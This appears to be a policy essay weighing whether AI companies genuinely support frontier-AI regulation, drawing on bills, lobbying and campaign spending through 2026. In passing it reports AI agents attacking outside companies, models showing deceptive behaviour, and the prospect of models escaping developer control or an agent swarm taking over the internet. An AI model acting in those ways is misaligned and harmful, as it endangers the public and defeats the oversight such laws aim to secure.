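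CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) attributes the final amendments in SB 315 to requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the nonprofit Secure AI. Some made the bill stricter by adding requirements for safety plans and new fees. Others delayed the audits until 2028 and clarified that the act creates no civil liability. CNHI's report doesn't identify who requested each amendment, so both supporters and critics of Anthropic could find support in it.

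OpenAI has been unusually open about its reasons. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls the strategy "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws that together serve as a national standard until Congress enacts one. Lehane lists safety plans, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warns that states that go beyond them risk "policy creep." Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had asked California to excuse it from state rules.

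A company that opposed the first state law can have good reason to support the third, because accepting another law costs less as more states adopt the same text. Suppose the company already spends $20 million a year complying with California's law. A copy in another state would add $1 million, while a stricter law would add $10 million. The company would still prefer that the other state did nothing. But if the stricter law has more than a 10 percent chance of passing, fighting every bill will cost more than $1 million on average, so the company does better to support the copy.

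This explains OpenAI's record better than a change of heart does, though employee pressure and its own security failures may also have influenced it. OpenAI's conduct on audits elsewhere is one way to test this explanation. In an article for the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, the company praised annual audits as the most significant part of the new law, and its July statement lists them as essential. If Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, was right that OpenAI worked against mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states, the company was supporting audits that had already become law while trying to keep other states from requiring them.

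Anthropic's record is more consistent. It opposed the shield, claims to have been the first lab to support SB 315, and since 2024 has favored laws that require companies to be honest about their testing. It has also wanted those laws to be milder than their sponsors first proposed. Interest alignment explains both tendencies, as it did for the employers who wanted workmen's compensation but fought over the benefits. The state laws don't prove that Anthropic would accept a rule that could stop it from releasing a model, because the only state to pass such a rule withdrew it before it took effect.

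### What businesses told the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for AI across most of the economy, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. A year before proposing the law, the European Commission asked the public what it should contain. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses the answers to compare what businesses and other groups wanted.

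The Commission received 1,216 responses between February and June 2020. The researchers removed those from private citizens, from organizations outside the EU and from anyone whose identity was missing, which left 505. About 40 percent came from companies and business associations. The questionnaire asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was for the law to include each of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. The researchers averaged each respondent's six ratings into a score for how strict a law it wanted, and calculated a second score the same way from six questions about the dangers of AI.

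| Group | Concern about AI (1–5) | Preferred strictness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses called mandatory rules important, but less important than every other group did. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, where companies had more to gain from light rules and other groups had probably seen more of AI's problems.

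Hacker and Pierson's warning applies to the score of 4.18 out of 5, which may overstate support for regulation. The Commission had already published its options for a law, so respondents were commenting on a plan that was likely to go ahead. A company that wanted no law had little to gain by giving every requirement a 1, because officials might then have ignored its answers. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering a public questionnaire. The study's comparison between groups is more reliable, because all of them answered the same questions in the same circumstances.

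Tallberg and colleagues also found that technology companies worried somewhat less about AI than other businesses did, yet wanted about equally strict rules (4.06 against 4.22). They suggest that technology companies may value a predictable legal environment. This is possible, but the sample included only about 50 technology companies, too few to show that the two groups wanted equally strict rules. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is weak evidence of what frontier developers want now.

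### The AI Act and its code of practice

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, the category with the AI Act's heaviest duties. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a company can want licenses for future models and think that its current ones are safe enough. But Congress was nowhere near passing the strict law Altman supported, while European officials were drafting the rules OpenAI wanted to keep mild, which would soon bind the company.

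That summer, the heads of OpenAI, Google and other companies were calling for AI regulation in general terms. But when the European Parliament adopted a strict version of the AI Act in June, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for a laxer one. Tallberg and colleagues cite the letter as typical of business lobbying.

The final EU AI Act does impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act and created legal uncertainty.

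Signing the EU's AI code of practice is weak evidence that a company wanted the AI Act. The law was already in force, and signatories could expect simpler dealings with the regulator. Google signed while warning that the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Within weeks, OpenAI also used its signature to ask California to accept the code in place of state rules. Meta's refusal to sign is more informative because it gave up those advantages. The code's duties are harder for a publisher of open weights to meet, so Meta may have been protecting its business model.

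In June 2025 the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a pause in the Act's implementation, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products.

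The case for waiting was partly practical, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The postponed rules also fall mostly on businesses that use AI for particular purposes and on their suppliers. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's proposal still let it enforce them with fines from August 2026. A frontier developer could therefore support the delay in 2026 and still accept the rules on its own models. A request to postpone those fines would be much stronger evidence that the developer did not want to be bound.

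## The record on federal legislation in 2026

The largest companies began by asking Washington for protection from state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google urged the White House to support federal preemption. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the same measure. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

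Support for the ten-year ban is good evidence of what a company wanted in 2025, because Congress was offering no federal rules in return. A company that only disliked the patchwork of state laws could have asked for a single national standard. It might have hoped that Congress would write one later, but once the ban had stopped states from regulating, the company would have had little reason to help.

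The mood had changed by September 2026, when Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that summer, and the federal government had imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Officials settled the matter with Anthropic's executives in "a whirlwind series of phone calls," according to Politico reporting summarized in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

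After the export controls, having no new law meant that a frontier developer risked sudden orders from the White House. In the earlier worked example, a developer valued no new law at 100 and a weak law at 90. If this risk cuts the value of no new law to 80, the developer will genuinely prefer the weak law, even though it cares no more about safety than before. Some of the new enthusiasm for legislation is therefore probably real, but limited to laws that would restrain the government as well as the companies.

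### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

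On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that deals only with frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire federally licensed outside auditors. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would issue the licenses, set the minimum contents of safety plans, and adjust the computing threshold as the technology changed.

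In return, developers would get one national standard. The sponsors' summary presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety.

In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Senate leaders that a federal law should, at a minimum, have the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to add stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the letter (ARI, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee in the House over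 the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing a confidential draft bill to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft is the best piece of evidence about what an AI company wants from Congress, because Anthropic wrote it and didn't expect the public to read it. Companies usually react to text that someone else has written, so outsiders have to guess what they would have preferred.

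Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, compared the draft with FRONTIER in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The table combines that comparison with details from Restrepo and Bot Mutiny.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them and oversees their work | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
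| Blocking a model | The government can stop the deployment of a risky model | Commerce must persuade a federal judge, and no other agency may suspend a model |
| Harm threshold | Developers' published plans must include thresholds for catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Rulemaking | Commerce can set and revise minimum requirements for safety plans | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
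| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier safety, but not on child safety | Does the same, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. That rule would still let a lab pay in full for a critical report and hire a more agreeable evaluator the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Under FRONTIER, Commerce could withdraw a lenient auditor's license.

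The clause on blocking models drew the angriest criticism. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a judge in Washington, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

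For example, stopping a model for a month might cost its developer and users $2 billion, while leaving it running carried a 5 percent chance of a cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which exceeds the cost of stopping the model, so the judge should stop it. But the draft requires the judge to consider the $2 billion and does not require considering the $5 billion. The judge would know about the risk, because Commerce would have had to prove an imminent danger first, but a developer's lawyers could still exploit the omission. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law.

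Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, which uses them mainly to define the dangers that a developer must plan for and report. The draft uses them to determine when the government may act. It is reasonable to set a higher threshold for taking a product off the market than for requiring a plan, which only means some paperwork for the company. But the draft also requires the danger to be imminent, and limits it to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. In September, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Under the draft, the government could not have blocked any current model because of that forecast. It would have had to wait for a model that posed the danger and then win in court.

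The lack of rulemaking authority is the part of Anthropic's draft that is hardest to reconcile with the company's public statements. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Yet the draft would have overridden state laws and left the Commerce Department unable to set stricter standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. One would expect a company worried about slow institutions to want an agency that could update the rules between acts of Congress.

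Hashim liked the draft's provisions on the security of AI companies, and thought it dealt better than FRONTIER with containment failures and with AI that automates AI research. These provisions would also bind Anthropic, and they concern the dangers Anthropic talks about most.

The draft also addresses a real risk that a president with broad power to block models could use it to punish a company for its politics or extract favors from it. Anthropic had just lost the use of two models through a series of phone calls. An independent judge is a sensible protection against such abuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously, but thinks Anthropic got the balance wrong because it feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. As a narrower safeguard, Congress could let Commerce stop a model at once and give the developer a quick hearing afterwards.

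The draft does little to raise rivals' costs, because its protections would have covered every frontier developer, including Anthropic's closest competitors. It looks more like the 1965 cigarette law, under which the industry accepted modest federal duties and got relief from stricter state ones. The draft counts as capture through weak rules if Anthropic's influence would have left the public with a worse law than FRONTIER.

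### How Anthropic explained the draft

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the framework the company had been promoting since June, and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." After a weekend of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

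*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into bill text, which congressional offices had wanted to see. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only for "a very strong federal standard." Cimino added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unrestrained. The revised text, according to Cimino, would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold.

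Cimino conceded less on the power to halt a model. Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace hazards, but thought this power needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that even the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

Cimino added that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with Politico's account, in which the text prohibits any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model and so would have removed some of the government's existing powers. If Cimino was right, the draft would not have prevented the action that had hurt Anthropic most that summer, which makes it less likely that the company wanted the clause to protect itself from the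 White House.

Mowshowitz rightly argues that a company that wants a strict law and expects Congress to dilute it should open with something stricter than it hopes to get. Anthropic opened with something weaker than FRONTIER, a bill already before the House, though it could have started from that bill's text. Republicans still controlled Congress, so a modest bill may have looked like the only kind that could pass, but FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors.

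EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that in December Amodei described the document as something short of a formal bill, acknowledged mistakes, and said that he had not read it and that the team had gone beyond its task. If that is true, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei wants, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for, and congressional staff usually meet the lobbyists. His explanation also fits badly with the spokesperson's statement in October, and he gave it only after the draft had become an embarrassment.

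Anthropic does poorly when its private and public positions are compared. Cimino promised to bring the text closer to the intentions of the company's published framework, which amounts to admitting that the private version asked for more preemption than the public one.

### Amodei's essays on pacing

While the lobbyists were circulating the draft, Amodei was publicly asking for much more. In his September essay, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then try to include authoritarian states. He compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He uses *pacing* to mean letting training and technical progress continue while giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders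 time to confirm that they have.

The essay also explains why he had not asked for this before. In 2023, when others called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network. Studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behavior often enough for researchers to learn from it, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about research, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which would have given up its chance to catch OpenAI if the industry had paused in 2023.

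Cimino said the draft bill left out pacing because the ideas were too new to put into legal language. That may explain the omission, but it doesn't explain the weak rules for evaluators, since Anthropic could have written stronger ones in June.

The November essay then set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

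1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is one way to do this.
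5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

These principles reverse several clauses that critics had attacked six weeks earlier. Evaluators would need a license. The government could act against an "unacceptable risk to the public," with no minimum number of deaths. It would follow "a well-defined administrative process," whereas the draft had required it to persuade a judge who owed it no deference. Amodei was still worried about abuse and wanted to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." None of the five principles addresses preemption, on which Cimino had promised new wording.

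Broockman's method is to ask what else changed between October and November. In that time, critics humiliated Anthropic over the leak, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Any of these could have led the company to ask for more, except perhaps the share sale, since new investors might not welcome stricter rules. The September essay had already asked for embedded evaluators and limits on speed, so those requests were not a reaction to the leak or the vote, though its author may have expected the Democrats to win. The requests for stronger blocking power and licensed evaluators appeared only afterwards, and there is much less evidence that he had wanted them all along.

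Anthropic has also done some of what it asks the law to require. Besides its 14-day wait, it began working with embedded evaluators after the September essay. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

Using the evaluators is what CSET calls an installment cost, meaning one that recurs. The two-month delay is the more impressive sacrifice if the company could have started the run in November. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a shortage of computing power or unfinished research might have delayed the run anyway. Both acts are closely related to the law Amodei proposes, but they don't show that Anthropic would let a government stop one of its models, because the company can still end either arrangement itself.

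### How others responded

Altman and Musk welcomed the September essay. OpenAI responded to the November essay by proposing limits on superintelligence that are in some ways more ambitious than Amodei's plan but rely on agreement among the labs. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because one company's defection could put the public at risk. A company that wanted to appear concerned without being bound would prefer OpenAI's version, but so would one that thought Congress was too slow to rely on. It is therefore hard to infer OpenAI's motive from its proposal alone.

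The federal proposals give little support to David Sacks's charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture. FRONTIER places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and Amodei's principles apply to companies at the frontier, where training costs already exclude most start-ups. A limit on the speed of progress might protect a leading company from its closest competitors, but those competitors are also very large companies.

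The leaked draft supports nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wanted federal rules light enough for it to accept and broad enough to block stricter ones. Sacks and the safety advocates can't easily both be right about the same text, because rules too weak to burden Anthropic would not bankrupt many of its rivals. Sacks and the advocates do agree that a company should not write the law that governs it.

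### The bills in December

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan had revised FRONTIER, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and a group of House members had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

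| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with power to block a model but no binding federal safety standards | A license before any advanced model's release | Government safety standards that models must meet, with power to block release |
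| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator can require them |
| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The last row shows how much the politics of preemption had changed since 2025, when the House voted to block state AI regulation for ten years.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would place evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It goes further than he did by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Its weakness is that most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, although the government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, companies would not have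 to follow most of it until September 2028, a year after the end of the period in which Amodei feared an uncontrollable swarm.

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as a formal version of the Trump administration's existing approach. For a company that already needs informal approval from the White House, a statute with known criteria and a right of appeal could be an improvement. The company's support for MONITOR would then be genuine, but it would not show that the company prefers licensing to having no approval requirement.

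Companies can also endorse these bills at little risk while President Trump is in office. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted and that supporters would need enough votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction. If Cohen is right, an endorsement is weak evidence that a company wants a bill to pass. Suppose a bill would cost a company $100 million. If the company's endorsement raised the bill's chance of becoming law from 5 to 6 percent, the endorsement would cost it only $1 million on average, which good publicity could easily repay. If the endorsement raised the chance by 20 percentage points, it would cost $20 million.

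### The White House Accord

The companies have already accepted a milder arrangement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September. Amodei writes that it encourages industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The administration's AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to this deadline, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The companies would therefore choose their auditors before knowing what standards the auditors would have to apply.

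The accord is at least faster than legislation. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and most of the SAFE AI Act would probably start later still. If the six companies meet the deadline and give their auditors real access, outsiders will learn something useful well before any statute could require it.

But a company risks little by signing, because the accord carries no fines and an auditor who finds something alarming cannot stop a release. Signing may even have helped companies that wanted no law, since they could tell Congress that they were already under supervision. So the signatures don't distinguish companies that want rules from those that don't. Nvidia signed, though its chief executive had said the same month that the country needed no new laws. It will be more revealing if a company publishes its auditor's criticisms or asks Congress to make the audits compulsory, because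 it would then be giving up the ability to keep criticisms private or to refuse an audit.

### Applying the tests to each company

Anthropic has the longest and most contradictory federal record. It opposed the 2025 ban on state laws while its main competitors sought protection from those laws, it asked for mandatory testing before the election, and it has accepted some burdens that its rivals have not. All of this favors interest alignment. But the company's own draft weakened the most important enforcement clauses. Most likely, Anthropic does prefer a federal safety law to none, but its staff protect the company first when they write the text. A revised draft with licensed evaluators and a usable blocking power would show that Anthropic's lobbyists were following the November principles.

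OpenAI has asked for some form of preemption since 2025. Its June 2026 agenda and its "reverse federalism" are both consistent with accepting regulation as long as there is only one set of rules. The December bills test this unusually well because they would add federal duties without removing any state ones. If OpenAI supported one of them, it would be accepting the overlapping rules it has spent nearly two years trying to avoid. If it opposed all three only because they lack preemption, a single standard probably matters more to it than the safety rules do.

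Outsiders have less evidence by which to judge Google and Microsoft. Both were reportedly lobbying for the ten-year ban in 2025. The global pact that Demis Hassabis endorsed in November 2026 would bind Google only after many governments had agreed on it, and Mustafa Suleyman's remarks that week were about regulation in general. Neither man committed his company to a clause it might dislike. Both may be sincere, but they run AI businesses inside much larger corporations whose lobbyists may have different instructions.

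Elon Musk controls SpaceX and can speak for it. His endorsement of SB 1047 is better evidence that he supports binding regulation than his backing for Amodei's slowdown, because the bill would have bound his own AI company and had a real chance of becoming law. Support for a slowdown is harder to interpret when it comes from a company that is behind its competitors.

Meta backed the 2025 ban, according to the Financial Times. Its signature on the White House Accord is the only sign in this federal record of a softer position. Meta has a commercial reason to resist all three December bills, and also a practical one, because it cannot recall open weights once it has released them. Nvidia's position is the clearest, since Huang openly opposes new laws.

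The largest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show how the companies rank the three bills against one another and against having no law. Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no company's position on any of them, and two of the bills were only days old when it appeared. A company that has not yet commented may still be reading the text. The members of Congress who wrote the bills could learn more by asking each developer which clauses it would keep if it could not get the preemption it wanted.

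## Political spending and the companies' allies

Companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying, though they don't have to tell Congress which of the December bills they would accept. Some political groups also have to name their donors, so outsiders can compare what companies say with what they and their executives fund.

A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofit advocacy groups can also spend on elections, usually without naming their donors, and critics call this *dark money*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to both kinds of group before the 2026 midterms.

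Political spending costs a company more than a statement does, but donors have more than one reason to spend. Suppose a developer spends $1 million helping a candidate who supports a safety law and is certain to win. The developer gains the candidate's goodwill whether or not it wants the law. If it spends the same money in a close race, it may change who votes on the law, and it risks antagonizing an opponent who could win. Spending in close races is therefore better evidence of what a donor wants, and spending to attack a candidate is better still.

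### The two networks

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Public First, founded to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The figures below come from two Citation Needed trackers of election filings, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

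| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main disclosed individual donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic executives and staff, $3.15 million |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
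| Largest single target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Leading the Future has announced raising much more than its filings show. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the main super PAC's receipts at $75.5 million through March, nearly all from the four people in the table. The announced total may include pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

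Pledges can also fall through. Around the start of October, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Lovely's headline, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), attributes the decision to staff pressure.

All of Leading the Future's spending against candidates went into defeating Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. New York had already weakened the act by the June primary, so the spending could not change that law, but it could keep Bores out of Congress and warn other legislators. The spending is strong evidence that the network's donors opposed laws like the original RAISE Act, although it doesn't show that OpenAI as a company shared their view.

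Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but not to an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future's money may not have decided the race, because Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, but the trackers' lower figure fits better with Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which found that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores.

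After the primaries, both networks avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future copied its model from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) describes how crypto groups spread small sums among candidates who were sure to win, to reward loyalty and improve the groups' win record. Leading the Future's spending in safe seats is therefore weak evidence about any particular law.

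The network's super PACs spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That was the most the network spent on any competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First spent about $1 million to support Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who has since become a lead sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. The money may not have led to the bill, since a group that wants regulation would look for Republicans who already favor it. But Maloy's bill would regulate Anthropic, whose employees helped fund the Public First network, more strictly than the company's own leaked draft would.

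### Anthropic's $40 million

In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, bringing its total to $40 million. Election filings can't confirm that total because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and Citation Needed's tracker lists only the first $20 million. The total therefore depends on Anthropic's own statement, though a company preparing to sell shares had little reason to invent a gift. The super PACs' filings list a separate $3.15 million that employees gave from their own money, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

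Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer reported in April that neither organization had previously disclosed this condition, and that prominent news stories had described the money as funding for super PACs (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*).

A donor that keeps its promise to fund only public education may still make it easier for a nonprofit to pay for an election campaign. Suppose the nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and wants to spend $40 million each on public education and elections. A $20 million gift for education covers the shortfall, so the nonprofit can pay for its entire election campaign with the other donors' money.

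The network also has backers other than Anthropic. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brad Carson, one of the network's leaders, said in a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given too.

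The gifts are better evidence of Anthropic's preferences than its essays. When it announced the second gift, the company asked for civil penalties and for government power to slow or block dangerous models. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and no strict federal law was close to passing. But $40 million is about 0.004 percent of Anthropic's valuation at the time, which was nearly $1 trillion, so a company that mainly wanted a good reputation could have afforded it. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Three months later, the leaked draft bill offered a much weaker blocking power than the one the gifts were meant to promote.

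### What the companies spend on lobbying

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. The first-quarter figures are from Axios's *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from Issue One, a group that campaigns to limit money in politics. A dash means the source gives no figure.

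| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | – | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent nearly four times as much as Anthropic in those six months. In the third quarter, Meta again spent the most on lobbying of the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

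These figures are only roughly comparable, because the organizations that compile them count differently. For the second quarter, Axios reports that Google spent $3.57 million, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet. POGO says Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million.

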